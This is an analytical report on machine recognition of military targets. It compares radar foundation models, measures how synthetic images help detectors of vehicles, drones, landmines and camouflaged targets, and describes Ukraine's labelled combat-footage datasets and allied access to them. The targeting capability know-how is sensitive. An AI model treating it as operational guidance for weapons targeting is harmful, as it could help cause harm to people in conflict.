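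The strongest model in the original matched test was SARATR-X, a foundation model for radar. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024, *SARATR-X*) pretrained it on 180,000 unlabelled images from 14 public datasets. They used unlabelled images because there were too few expert analysts to label existing radar images. To reduce the effect of speckle, the model learned to predict edges and outlines instead of raw pixels. After fine-tuning, it scored 96.4% in the matched test, 26.4% from new directions and 19.5% against new backgrounds. In woodland it scored 2.7%, about the same as guessing among 40 types.

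### Sixteen pretrained models on ten tasks

The most thorough comparison, *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (Inkawhich, 2025), comes from the US Air Force Research Laboratory and covers 16 pretrained models. Nine were trained on web pictures or satellite photographs and three on radar images. Inkawhich made the other four by taking DINOv2, a self-supervised model trained on web pictures, and continuing its pretraining on unlabelled radar images. DINOv2 learns to give similar descriptions to different crops of the same picture, so it does not have to reproduce speckle pixel by pixel.

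Two of these four models matter most here. The base radar model learned from about 110,000 images, mostly of ships, with some of land cover and simulated civilian vehicles. The extended radar model also learned from the 68,091 training images of ATRNet-STAR's matched test, without their labels.

Seven of the ten tasks come from ATRNet-STAR, including a second matched test that adds MSTAR's vehicles. Two use MSTAR alone, and the last uses SAMPLE, with simulated images for training and real ones for testing. In the first round, Inkawhich left every model unchanged and used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new image the label of the training image with the most similar description.

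| Model | Pretraining images | Average accuracy over ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, with labels | 26.8% |
| DINOv2, three sizes | Web pictures | 28.9–30.7% |
| DINOv3, 304 million weights | Satellite photographs | 25.6% |
| DINOv3, 304 million weights | Web pictures | 30.8% |
| DINOv3, 6.7 billion weights | Web pictures | 34.4% |
| SARATR-X, two versions | Radar | 43.2–44.6% |
| SAR-SimCLR, 11 million weights | Radar | 60.3% |
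| Base radar model | Web pictures, then radar | 61.6% |
| Extended radar model | Web pictures, then radar with ATRNet-STAR | 79.6% |

Model size helped very little. The largest DINOv3 has 78 times as many weights as the smallest DINOv2 but scored only five points higher. Training the smallest DINOv2 further on 110,000 radar images added 32 points.

More surprisingly, in Inkawhich's comparison the DINOv3 trained on satellite photographs did worse than its twin trained on web pictures, even though satellite photographs share radar's view from above. Inkawhich suspects that satellite photographs teach a model about scenes, whereas web pictures teach it about objects. *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 116 models relevant to radar, suggests that training on overhead photographs could prepare a model for radar, but calls this a hypothesis that needs testing. One pair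 of models cannot settle the question, but Inkawhich's result suggests that a shared viewpoint is not enough.

### What fine-tuning recovers

A nearest-neighbour classifier is a harsh test, and few engineers would use one if they had time to train something better. Inkawhich therefore also adapted four of the models in four other ways. Two of these methods freeze the model and train only a one-layer or two-layer classifier on top of it. The other two also change the model itself, either through LoRA or by fine-tuning all the weights. The table gives average accuracy over the ten tasks.

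| Method | Weights trained | DINOv2 | SARATR-X | Base radar model | Extended radar model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | None | 29.5% | 43.2% | 61.6% | 79.6% |
| One-layer classifier | Up to 0.03 million | 36.6% | 42.7% | 54.7% | 75.3% |
| Two-layer classifier | 0.6–1.2 million | 47.5% | 56.8% | 63.8% | 80.8% |
| LoRA and two-layer classifier | 0.7–1.4 million | 71.7% | 71.3% | 73.5% | 84.0% |
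| All weights | 66–87 million | 70.5% | 75.1% | 74.4% | 79.1% |

LoRA cuts the base radar model's lead over DINOv2 from 32 points to two by training about 110,000 weights inside a model of 86 million. So a model pretrained without radar images can be adapted to them quite well. It is unclear how much the web pretraining contributes, because Inkawhich did not train the same network from random weights for comparison.

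The ranking of the models also depends on how they are adapted. SARATR-X is far behind the base radar model when both use a nearest-neighbour classifier, but slightly ahead when all the weights are retrained. Models that learned by filling in hidden parts of images often need this full retraining, so an army that can only run a frozen model might choose a different one from an army that can retrain.

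These averages are weak evidence on the data objection, because the tasks had plenty of labels. The matched ATRNet-STAR test, for example, has about 1,700 labelled training images per vehicle type. Inkawhich repeated that test with only 10 to 500 labels per type, averaging over ten random selections for each number of labels. These are the results with LoRA.

| Labels per type | DINOv2 | SARATR-X | Base radar model | Extended radar model |
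|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.8% | 13.2% | 22.1% | 51.7% |
| 25 | 25.3% | 23.3% | 34.2% | 65.4% |
| 50 | 39.7% | 35.2% | 45.5% | 74.3% |
| 100 | 61.5% | 52.1% | 60.5% | 82.7% |
| 250 | 82.7% | 75.4% | 79.6% | 91.6% |
| 500 | 91.8% | 88.2% | 90.1% | 96.1% |

Web pretraining helps much less with radar images than with photographs. With 25 labelled radar images per type, DINOv2 reached 25.3%, whereas the fine-tuned model in TNO's vehicle test reached 93.3% with 16 photographs per type. The radar test has more types, many of them similar, but that is unlikely to explain a 68-point gap.

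Pretraining on radar images from other sources helped only a little. The base radar model led DINOv2 by seven to nine points with 10 or 25 labels per type, but no longer led with 100. Adding unlabelled images of the target vehicles, taken by the target sensor, helped much more. With 10 labels per type, this extended model did better than either DINOv2 or the base model did with 50. With 100, it matched DINOv2 with 250.

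The comparison is fair in that none of the test images were in the extended model's pretraining data. But it is close to a best case, because the pretraining and test images are random samples from the same flights over the same vehicles. The result therefore applies to an army that already has many radar images of the vehicles it wants to recognise and only needs to name them.

### New directions, new backgrounds and an overlap in the data

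The table below shows how three of the models, all adapted with LoRA, did when one condition changed.

| Test | DINOv2 | Base radar model | Extended radar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched conditions | 98.6% | 98.2% | 99.4% |
| New frequency band | 95.2% | 94.0% | 97.6% |
| New polarisation | 87.7% | 84.5% | 95.5% |
| Steeper view | 45.6% | 44.1% | 63.8% |
| New directions | 34.8% | 36.6% | 66.0% |
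| New backgrounds | 23.0% | 27.1% | 47.6% |

A model can be brittle to some changes in its data and not others. All three models performed well on a new frequency band, but the extended model lost a third of its accuracy when vehicles appeared from new directions and half when the background changed. The other two lost far more.

A small part of these losses comes from having fewer training labels, not from the change in conditions. The tests with new directions and new backgrounds provide fewer than 20,000 labelled training images, compared with 68,091 for the matched test. With 500 labels per type, or 20,000 in all, the extended model still scored 96.1% in matched conditions and the base model 90.1%. The shortage of labels explains about three percentage points of the extended model's loss and eight of the base model's.

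A more serious problem with the extended model's scores is that the model must have been pretrained on about 70% of the images in the tests with changed conditions, though without their labels. Its pretraining data are a random 70% of the benchmark's 97,375 images, and those tests draw on the same pool. Inkawhich acknowledges the overlap in an appendix and accepts that it would be "a major violation" in an ordinary test of generalisation.

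Inkawhich defends this as transductive learning, in which a model trains on the unlabelled test images before classifying them. That is realistic for some military work. An army could fly its radar over a new region, add the unlabelled images to the pretraining data, and have the model classify the vehicles a few days later. The 66.0% and 47.6% are reasonable estimates of how well the model would then perform.

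These results are not evidence that the model can handle conditions absent from its training data. The base radar model is a fair test of that, since its pretraining included nothing from ATRNet-STAR. It scored 36.6% on images from new directions and 27.1% on images with new backgrounds, within about four points of a model pretrained only on web pictures. On this evidence, pretraining on general radar images has barely improved robustness to either change.

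The overlap may not account for the whole gap between the two radar models, because the extended model's training also included more images of the right vehicles in familiar conditions. Separating the two effects would require pretraining a model only on images from each test's training conditions, such as the sandstone and bare soil. The experiment would take few resources and be much more informative about robustness than another point on the matched test.

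An older approach did better than the base model against new backgrounds. HDANet, a narrow radar network, learns to separate the vehicle from its surroundings as well as to identify it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it scored 33.6% against new backgrounds, although its 89.1% in matched conditions was well below the base model's 98.2%. In woodland it scored 27.6%, compared with 2.7% for SARATR-X. Small differences between the studies mean little, because Inkawhich gives each vehicle type equal weight while Liu and colleagues give each image equal weight. HDANet scored only 16.4% from new directions, but its result against new backgrounds suggests that training a model to separate the vehicle from its surroundings can help more with a confusing background than pretraining does.

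The choice of fine-tuning method matters just as much, but a matched test cannot detect the difference. Inkawhich fine-tuned the extended model in two ways, with LoRA and by updating all its weights. Matched accuracy was 99.4% with LoRA and 99.5% with full fine-tuning, but LoRA was more accurate from new directions (66.0% versus 43.7%) and against new backgrounds (47.6% versus 33.9%). This hidden effect is almost three times as large as the similar effect of learning rate in the ImageNet experiments.

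### From simulated images to real ones

SAMPLE is a collection of paired simulated and real radar images of MSTAR's ten types of military vehicle. In the version that Inkawhich used, all the labelled training images are simulated and all the test images are real, so it tests whether a model can learn to recognise vehicles in real radar images without any labelled real examples.

Used unchanged with a nearest-neighbour classifier, DINOv2 fails this test, scoring 20.6% where guessing would get 10%. The reason is visible in a plot of its descriptions, which separate simulated vehicles from real ones but do little to separate vehicle types. The base radar model scored 59.5% and the extended model 72.9%, although the extended model's pretraining included no images from SAMPLE. This is the best evidence that the extended model learned something more general from the ATRNet-STAR images than the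 benchmark's vehicles and backgrounds.

LoRA raised the extended model to 79.3%, but SARATR-X did best, reaching 89.0% when all its weights were fine-tuned. It may have had an advantage because it had probably seen unlabelled real images of the same ten vehicle types. The list of pretraining data in *SARATR-X-v2* indicates that the original SARATR-X had learned from both MSTAR and SAMPLE. If so, the result fits the pattern in the few-label tests, where pretraining on unlabelled images of the right vehicles helped more than any other kind.

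### Radar models from 2026

Newer models have raised the scores, but not equally for all conditions. SARATR-X-v2, from July 2026, learned from about 320,000 unlabelled images. For each point in an image, it compares the average brightness on either side:

g = log(mean of one side) − log(mean of the other side)

Any factor that multiplies both sides equally cancels out, and averaging reduces the remaining speckle. The model learns to predict a combination of these contrasts at several scales. It scored 98.4% on ATRNet-STAR in matched conditions, where there was little room for improvement.

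*XuanJian-DINOSAR* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents a direct successor to Inkawhich's models. The new model also started from DINOv2 and was trained further on 367,285 radar images. The main addition is a second copy of each image with artificial speckle and altered brightness. The model is trained to describe every small patch of the copy the same way as the matching patch of the original.

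Their model scored 77.2% on images taken from new directions, 11 points above Inkawhich's extended model, and 71.3% on images taken from a steeper angle, a gain of more than seven points. It scored 48.3% against new backgrounds, a gain of less than one point, and only 35.0% in woodland. The training method may explain the difference, since it teaches the model to ignore changes in grain and brightness but never changes the terrain around a vehicle.

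The gain from new directions was uneven. The model scored 88% on the 60 degrees that mirror the training range and 71% to 76% over the half-circle furthest from it. Most vehicles are nearly symmetrical, so the mirrored views probably looked much like the training views.

The new scores should also be discounted for the same reason as Inkawhich's. Wu and colleagues write that they kept test images out of pretraining, but they count all 68,091 of ATRNet-STAR's matched training images in the pretraining set, and the tests with changed conditions also draw on those images. Chen and colleagues consider such overlap inevitable in radar research because there are so few public datasets that researchers use the same ones for pretraining and testing. An armed force with unreleased radar images could test models without this overlap, and should do so before trusting any published robustness figure.

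General-purpose models that answer questions about images do not yet avoid the problem. Chen and colleagues explain that a model can learn from text what synthetic aperture radar is and still mistake speckle for ordinary image noise, or a radar shadow for a shadow cast by the sun. Language models built for radar did not clearly outperform those trained on a mix of satellite and aerial images. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of large, well-annotated public radar datasets.

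### Fewer labels, but more images from the right sensor

Developers of radar models broadly agree that training on unlabeled images can help when labels are scarce. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *SAMBA*, say the shortage of annotated images severely limits the use of radar target recognition, and they offer self-supervised pretraining as a way to ease it. Inkawhich's most important conclusion is that "data is gold, even if it's unlabeled".

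The few-label tests weaken the claim that a radar model needs thousands of labels per vehicle, since the extended model passed 80% with 100. But the model also needed 68,091 unlabelled images of the same vehicles, and a larger set of ship images was a poor substitute. The demand for data has shifted from labels to unlabelled images of the right kind of object, taken by the right sensor.

Armed forces can meet this demand more easily than they can label images in bulk. They have radar archives that no university can use, and some commercial satellite operators now publish radar images for free. Armed forces could also add images of a new enemy vehicle to the pretraining data as soon as a radar had captured them, before any analyst had identified the vehicle.

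However, ATRNet-STAR's "unlabelled" images still took human work to prepare. Each one is a small crop around a vehicle that Liu and colleagues had placed themselves, and their labellers had drawn a box round the vehicle before cutting it out. A military archive consists mostly of wide image strips showing fields, roofs and roads. A person or a detector would have to find the vehicles in those strips before a model could be pretrained on similar crops, and nobody has shown that pretraining on the raw strips would work as well.

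Unlabelled images are also a poor substitute for labels from a new theatre. In the test with new backgrounds, the extended model had been trained on unlabelled images from the city, factory and woodland, but its labels came only from sandstone and bare soil. It was wrong more than half the time. When its labels came from all five settings, it scored 99.4%, and with 500 labels per type it still scored 96.1%. An army moving from desert to forest should therefore expect to label some vehicles in the forest, even if it has plenty of radar images from there.

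## Whether synthetic images can replace real ones

Synthetic images come with labels, because whoever places a tank in a simulated forest already knows where it is. They could therefore save an army much of the work of labelling vehicles in every new theatre. If they worked as well as photographs, they would answer the data objection and most of the theatre objection, since the army could prepare for a theatre before arriving there. The radar results on SAMPLE were encouraging, but the best model had probably also learned from unlabelled real images of the same vehicles.

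### Rendering a vehicle or generating one

The older method is rendering, in which someone builds a 3D model of the vehicle and software places it in a scene and generates an image. The engineers control the geometry exactly. TNO's simulator varies the distance from 10 to 100 metres, turns the vehicle to any heading, tilts it, and combines three or four paint schemes with 100 backgrounds.

Simulators take a long time to develop, depend on the quality of their 3D models and need costly extensions for new settings, according to *Generative AI methods for synthesis of image data to train AI* (Fokkinga, Eker and colleagues, 2025). *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review by TNO and the Swedish Defence Research Agency, reports that rendered images also tend to vary less in fine detail than photographs, probably because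 their textures are simpler. A detector can then learn to rely on a feature found only in rendered images, as the roadside detector trained on game-engine images did.

The newer method uses an image generator, usually a diffusion model. During training, a program adds random noise to pictures and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by a written prompt. This method needs no 3D model, and the user can specify dust, evening light or a muddy road in the prompt. But general-purpose generators were trained on few military pictures, so a prompt for a Fennek scout car may produce a convincing armoured car that matches no real vehicle. Engineers can reduce this problem by fine-tuning the generator with LoRA on a few photographs of the right vehicle.

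Image generators are weakest at getting an object's viewpoint and shape right, which is what renderers do best. In TNO's tests, a fine-tuned generator often drew the vehicle from the front or slightly to one side when the prompt had asked for another view. Image-editing models have also enlarged a howitzer's barrel or removed it. These images are still labelled "howitzer", so a detector trained on them learns the wrong shape.

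The two methods can be combined. A program traces the outlines in a rendered image, and the generator fills them in with realistic surfaces and surroundings. This restores control over the viewpoint but again requires a 3D model.

### TNO's test with eight photographs per vehicle

Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues compared all of these methods in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (April 2026). They had 959 web photographs of 15 types of vehicle, including the Leopard and T-90 tanks, three howitzers and two trucks. They trained detectors with either 8 or 24 photographs of each type and tested them all on the same 449 real photographs.

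For each vehicle type, the team fine-tuned a separate version of the image generator FLUX.1 on the same 8 or 24 photographs that the detector would use. GPT-4 wrote new prompts, from which each version produced 150 pictures. The team also took 150 rendered images per type from TNO's simulator and used their outlines to make 150 edge-guided pictures. The detector, RF-DETR, was built on DINOv2, so it had already benefited from web pretraining.

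The team scored the detectors on mAP50, a form of mean average precision. A detector's box A counts as correct if it names the right type and overlaps the box B that a person drew by at least half of the area the two cover together:

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| ≥ 0.5

The score is the mean over the 15 types, with 100 as perfect, and the figures below are averages over three runs.

| Training images | 8 real per type | 24 real per type |
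|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Generated only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Edge-guided generated only | 52.9 | 55.8 |
| Real and generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and edge-guided | 76.0 | 88.2 |
| Real and simulated | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, generated and simulated | 79.1 | 88.4 |
| Real, edge-guided and simulated | 82.7 | 89.3 |

A model trained only on simulated images scored 26.6, so eight photographs of each vehicle were far more useful for training than 150 renders of it. They were also more useful than the 150 pictures that a generator made from those same photographs.

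Synthetic images were very useful, however, when combined with real photographs. Training on eight photographs per type plus simulated and edge-guided images scored 82.7, while training on 24 photographs per type alone scored 83.1, a difference well within the variation between runs. In this test, 4,500 synthetic images replaced 240 labelled photographs, or about 19 synthetic images per photograph.

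The table also allows a rough price for each kind of synthetic image. Suppose that, between 8 and 24 photographs, the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of their number. A score of s is then worth

N = 8 × 3^((s − 62.9) / 20.2)

photographs per type. On this estimate the plain generated images were worth about four extra photographs of each vehicle, the simulated images about ten, and the simulated and edge-guided images together between 15 and 16. The smaller figures are only approximate, since the curve rests on two points.

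The saving is proportionally smaller once all the real photographs are counted. Fokkinga and colleagues used another 150, ten per type, to choose the best version of each detector during training. The detector with 8 training photographs per type therefore depended on 18 labelled photographs per type, and the detector it was compared with depended on 34. A landmine study discussed below shows why an army could not safely use synthetic images for this step.

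The test photographs also came from the same web search as the training photographs, and most were close-ups. The experiment therefore provides evidence on the data objection, but little on brittleness or on whether a model would work when moved from one theatre to another.

### Why a few photographs matter so much

An earlier TNO study, *Combining simulated data, foundation models, and few real samples* (Heslinga, Eker and colleagues, 2024), used the same photographs with 12,000 simulated images and two other detectors. These were Mask R-CNN, which is conventional, and Grounding DINO, a foundation model that learned from a much larger collection of pictures and text. The study reports these mAP50 scores.

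| Real photographs per type | Mask R-CNN, real only | Mask R-CNN, with simulation | Grounding DINO, real only | Grounding DINO, with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 41.1 | – | 37.4 |
| 2 | 38.3 | 70.1 | 26.3 | 56.6 |
| 8 | 71.3 | 83.2 | 68.1 | 84.6 |
| 24 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 90.2 | 94.7 |

Mask R-CNN scored about as well with two photographs plus simulated images as with eight photographs alone. Grounding DINO scored 11 points lower with two photographs plus simulated images than with eight photographs alone. Reducing the number of real photographs by a factor of three or four is therefore closer to the best case than to what can generally be expected.

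A Mask R-CNN detector trained on only two photographs or only 12,000 renders was not usable, but one trained on both nearly was. This is probably because the renders show a vehicle from every side and at many distances, while the photographs show what it really looks like. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite evidence that detectors trained on real and on synthetic images differ mainly in their later layers, which combine simple cues such as edges into objects. A few photographs may be enough to correct how the detector combines those cues, whereas relearning the cues themselves would take many more. They still list the size of the effect as an open question.

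Training on simulated images alone can sometimes work. In earlier work by the same group, a detector trained only on renders reached an mAP50 of 95 on four quite distinct vehicles. The approach failed when it was extended to 15 types, several of them similar-looking tanks and howitzers. Renders may therefore be enough to teach a detector to tell a tank from a truck, but they work poorly for teaching it the small differences between one tank and another, which the 3D models may not reproduce.

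Variety in the renders also matters. Heslinga and colleagues made a second set of 12,000 renders with only four backgrounds, four headings and three distances. With two photographs per type, Mask R-CNN scored 54.1 with this set and 70.1 with the varied one. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that several studies have found adding variety more worthwhile than adding realism. This somewhat weakens the case for image generators, whose main attraction is realism.

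The benefit of synthetic images shrinks quickly as the number of real photographs grows. Simulation added 32 points to Mask R-CNN's score with two photographs per type, 12 with eight and fewer than three with 24. This is partly because a detector that already scores 87 has little room to improve. But in the 2026 test, the best synthetic mixture removed 53% of the shortfall from a perfect score with eight photographs and only 37% with 24, so limited room to improve can't be the whole explanation.

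The rest is probably duplication, because each new photograph supplies some of the angles and lighting that the synthetic images supplied, without their errors. A generator fine-tuned on 24 photographs also has no information about the vehicle beyond those photographs and its general pretraining. Fokkinga and colleagues could not tell whether their detector was nearing the best possible score or would have improved further with better synthetic images.

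An army that needs more images of common vehicles may do better to look for real photographs than to generate synthetic ones. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) cites a comparison in which classifiers trained on real pictures retrieved from Stable Diffusion's training data consistently outperformed classifiers trained on pictures that Stable Diffusion had generated.

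### Distant, hidden and camouflaged targets

Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026), in *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, tested a harder case than close-up photographs of tanks. Their detectors had to find small drones in thermal images, where half the drones were less than about 43 pixels long. They made 20,000 synthetic training images by generating thermal-looking backgrounds and rendering glowing drones in front of them. They measured performance with mAP, which averages a detector's score over increasingly strict requirements for how closely its predicted boxes overlap the true ones. Their largest RF-DETR detector scored 46.3 when trained only on the synthetic images, 69.8 when trained only on 100 real images, and 71.3 when trained on both.

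On the more lenient mAP50, the detector scored 88.0 when trained on synthetic images alone and 97.2 when trained on the 100 real ones. The detector trained on synthetic images therefore found most of the drones but boxed them loosely, which might be acceptable for warning a sentry. The gain from combining synthetic and real images was small and came from a single run, although every detector in the study improved. The team had picked the 100 real images from 2,700 to cover as much variety as possible, so they were better than a random hundred.

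Liiv and colleagues measured how their rendered drones differed from real ones in thermal images. Real drones heat unevenly, and the sharpness of the edges inside their images varied more than four times as much as in the rendered drones, which looked like uniform silhouettes. Thermal cameras also stretch the contrast of each scene automatically, in ways that differ between manufacturers, and the simulation left this step out.

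TNO has tried converting colour drone images into thermal ones to avoid having to simulate heat. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) describes a converter trained on matched pairs of colour and thermal images from three datasets, then applied to colour images from two others. Adding the converted images raised a vehicle detector's mAP from 50.8 to 60.1 on one and from 25.6 to 38.4 on the other. Real thermal images from the same places improved it more. A colour image does not show whether an engine has been running, so the converter cannot reliably reproduce the engine's heat. The method suits an army that has labelled colour video of a new area but no thermal video, which is a narrower problem than having neither.

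The best evidence on the theatre objection comes from *Diffuse the Object, Keep Its Label* (Malizia, Enting and colleagues, 2026), a study of detecting landmines hidden in grass. The method starts from ten unlabelled photographs of a site. A vision-language model writes code for a rough 3D copy of the vegetation, the program scatters 3D models of two types of mine in it, and a diffusion model fine-tuned on the photographs makes the result look real. The team trained one detector on 1,000 such images of a site in the United States and another on 22,756 labelled real images from a site in Italy, then tested both on real images from the American site.

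They scored the detectors on F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For this change of location, synthetic images of the target site worked better than real images taken elsewhere. On a scale from 0 to 1, the synthetic images scored 0.584, the real Italian images 0.393, and raw renders without the diffusion step 0.194. A single photograph of the site was almost as good as ten, scoring 0.562.

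The comparison is somewhat biased towards the synthetic images, because only 5,234 of the Italian images contained a mine and the detector trained on them had no information about the American site. The synthetic images also depended on how much the diffusion model could repaint the mine. With no limit, the mine disappeared into the grass, and with no repainting, it kept its artificial look. The best setting allowed a tenth of the repainting. Even so, a detector with an F1 of 0.584 is not reliable enough to declare a field safe to walk across.

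Malizia and colleagues also show why synthetic images are unsafe for testing. Nearly all their detectors had an mAP50 of at least 0.99, on a scale of 0 to 1, on synthetic images held back from training. On real images, the same detectors' F1 scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.62, so a tester with only the synthetic scores could not have told the best detector from the worst.

*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which TNO fine-tuned Grounding DINO, a foundation model, on 360 photographs of vehicles without camouflage. The model was clearly brittle, with a mean average precision (mAP) of 86.6 on similar photographs but 56.8 on 303 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. TNO then used two image-editing models to add camouflage to the training photographs. The better of the two raised the score on camouflaged vehicles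 to 69.9, recovering about 44% of the loss, without lowering the score on uncamouflaged ones.

Much of that gain did not depend on realism. Drawing black bars across the training photographs raised the score to 62.6, because the detector had to learn to recognise vehicles that were partly hidden. Against foliage, though, realistic leaves helped far more than bars, with a score of 74.2 compared with 58.6. The vehicles in these photographs were close and mostly easy to see, so the difficulty was in identifying them. The study did not test the separate task of finding a vehicle under camouflage netting at two kilometres.

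*Concentration, Not Uncertainty* (2026) found that generating more images of whatever the detector finds hardest worked no better than choosing at random. It tested this across 103 training runs on general camouflage benchmarks, which mostly show animals. The paper also found that 50 of the 76 images in one popular test set were altered copies of training images, so some published scores on hidden targets are probably too high.

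### Simulating an enemy nobody has seen

Every synthetic image in these studies shows something its makers already knew about. TNO's 15 vehicles all appear in public photographs, and 3D models of them exist. Malizia and colleagues assume that survey and clearance records have already identified the type of mine. A sceptic can object that a simulator contains only what its makers know or guess about the enemy, and that the dangerous cases are the ones they did not think of. Hofmeijer and colleagues largely agree. They say that some real variation may be impossible to predict, and so to model, and they doubt that the gap between synthetic and real images can ever close completely.

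The camouflage study shows that inaccurate synthetic images can make a detector worse. Multi-spectral camouflage, which armies use to hide vehicles from several kinds of sensor, is rare in the pictures that image generators learn from. When the editing models worked from a written description of it, the results looked unconvincing. The detector's score on real multi-spectral camouflage fell from 75.4 to 70.9 after the team added synthetic images from the better model.

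The usual reply is that a few captured or photographed examples can anchor the simulation. Stein and colleagues fine-tuned the editing model on 14 real photographs of multi-spectral camouflage, each paired with an edited copy that had the camouflage removed. The score rose to 76.5, and to 79.8 when synthetic images made up half the training set instead of a quarter, although the larger share lowered the score on other camouflage. These results give the reply some support, but the team never tried the simpler option of training the detector directly on the 14 photographs. That comparison is badly needed because, in the April experiment, a detector learned more from real photographs than from the pictures a generator made from them.

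The reply is weaker for a new vehicle than for new camouflage. Matching the results of 24 photographs with only 8 depended on renders and edge-guided pictures, and both require a 3D model. For a launcher that appeared last week, an army would at first have only the plain generator, which raised the score from 62.9 to 70.9. Someone could build a 3D model from the photographs, but they would have to guess at the sides that no photograph shows. Early photographs are also likely to resemble one another, for instance if they all come from one parade, whereas TNO's came from many places.

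A system could instead report an object it can't identify. *DroneGround* (Pandat, Rajasekhar and colleagues, 2026), a study of what drones carry, comes closest to testing this. The team rendered 100,000 images of 15 drones with six types of payload, such as bags, boxes and guns. One model finds the drone, and then PaliGemma, a vision-language model, describes the payload in words. The team fine-tuned PaliGemma on about 5,200 rendered images and 250 real ones. It reached an F1 of 96.3%, against 82.5% for a conventional detector with a fixed list of payloads.

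Synthetic data explain only part of this result. PaliGemma already scored 91.6% on the same cropped pictures before any fine-tuning, so most of its lead came from pretraining. The 3,500 test images also include both rendered and real ones, without separate scores for each, so we can't tell how well the system works on real drones.

To imitate an unknown payload, the team removed every gun from the fine-tuning data and then tested on guns. PaliGemma scored 80.4% and the conventional detector 42.7%. PaliGemma often succeeded by describing "a drone carrying an object below". The conventional detector was limited to its list of categories and could not describe objects as freely. That warning would be useful to an operator, even though it does not identify the object as a gun. However, guns were hardly new to PaliGemma, because it was pretrained on web pictures. The system failed mostly when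 the payload was tiny, blurred or hidden behind the drone's body.

Synthetic images reduce the number of real examples an army needs, but it still needs a few to start with. These are hard to get before a war but become much easier to collect once fighting begins. The war in Ukraine, for example, has produced large collections of drone video.

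## Combat data from Ukraine and its use in other theatres

When Elsa Kania warned in 2017 that operational data could be hard to obtain, few armies had recent video of a large conventional war. Ukraine now records more such video than people can watch, and has labelled millions of frames. Hardly anyone disputed one half of the data objection, that labelled combat data barely exist, but it is no longer true of every war. It is much less clear whether data from Ukraine would help an army fighting elsewhere. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, so most of the evidence comes from satellite images and from how armed forces use their models.

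### Ukraine's labelled footage and who can use it

Avengers Labs is the Ukrainian defence ministry's platform for training AI on battlefield footage. It holds 5 million annotated frames of tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones, according to the ministry's 2026 announcement *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Most of the frames come from DELTA, the network that Ukrainian units use to share video and mark enemy positions. The ministry used the dataset to train its own detection system, which processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The ministry says the system detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time.

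By the old rule of thumb of 5,000 examples per category, 5 million frames would be enough for a thousand types of target. But the frames come from video, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. At 30 frames a second, 5 million consecutive frames would make up 46 hours of video, though the annotators presumably drew them from far more footage. The ministry also gives no count for each type of target, and a dataset with a million pictures of trucks may contain very few of a rare air defence radar.

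*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the dataset came about. Volunteers began collecting and annotating footage in 2022 and later became the ministry's Avengers team. They had help from other volunteers and private companies, and wrote common labelling standards that covered matters such as resolution and season. Project Maven had to throw away its volunteers' inconsistent labels, so the standards may have mattered as much as the number of labellers. A drone manufacturer can ask for footage that matches its product's camera and altitude.

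Brave1, a defence technology cluster backed by the Ukrainian government, later built a data collection called the Dataroom with the American software company Palantir. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) reports that companies use it to train interceptor drones on military data about Russian aerial threats, chiefly Shahed attack drones. In January 2026, only Ukrainian companies had access. According to *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026), Ukraine opened a portal in March that gives allied governments and companies access to more than two million hours of combat drone footage. The portal adds more than five terabytes a day.

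In June 2026 the American company Enabled Intelligence, which holds the $700 million labelling contract connected with Maven, announced a collection of more than half a million hours of labelled drone footage from Ukraine. According to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026), the labels cover aerial objects, vehicle types and activity on the ground. Approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries can obtain the data. The company did not disclose where the footage came from.

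Half a million hours of video is a surprising amount to label. At one frame per second, it would come to 1.8 billion labelled frames, 360 times as many as Avengers Labs holds. Software probably produced many of the labels, or else many are coarse, such as a single tag for a whole clip. Either kind can be useful, but a buyer should ask which kind the dataset contains, because a model trained on another model's labels also learns that model's mistakes.

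Britain gained access to Avengers Labs in a deal signed on 24 August 2026, and the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* called Britain the platform's first international partner. Ukraine had shared combat data with allies before, but not the system for training models on it. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Ukraine anonymises the data and releases it after a delay, and that British companies work inside a secure perimeter from which they cannot download the dataset. The British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses, especially for drones that have lost communications or satellite navigation.

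The delay should matter little to a company teaching a model to recognise a T-72, but more to one trying to keep up with changes at the front. The ban on downloads could also make it harder to adapt models to other theatres, since a company that wanted to mix Ukrainian footage with its own desert or jungle images would have to bring those images to the platform, if Ukraine allowed it.

These arrangements are at an early stage. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* creates no legal obligations and starts with pilot projects. One pilot applies Ukrainian data in another theatre, to help turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that guard a British base, but neither government has published results. A defence source told Janes, a defence publisher, that Britain was also considering using the data for target identification. Ukraine promised Germany access to DELTA data in April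 (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). Denmark signed a letter of intent in November that covers Avengers Labs (Singsit, 2026, *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*).

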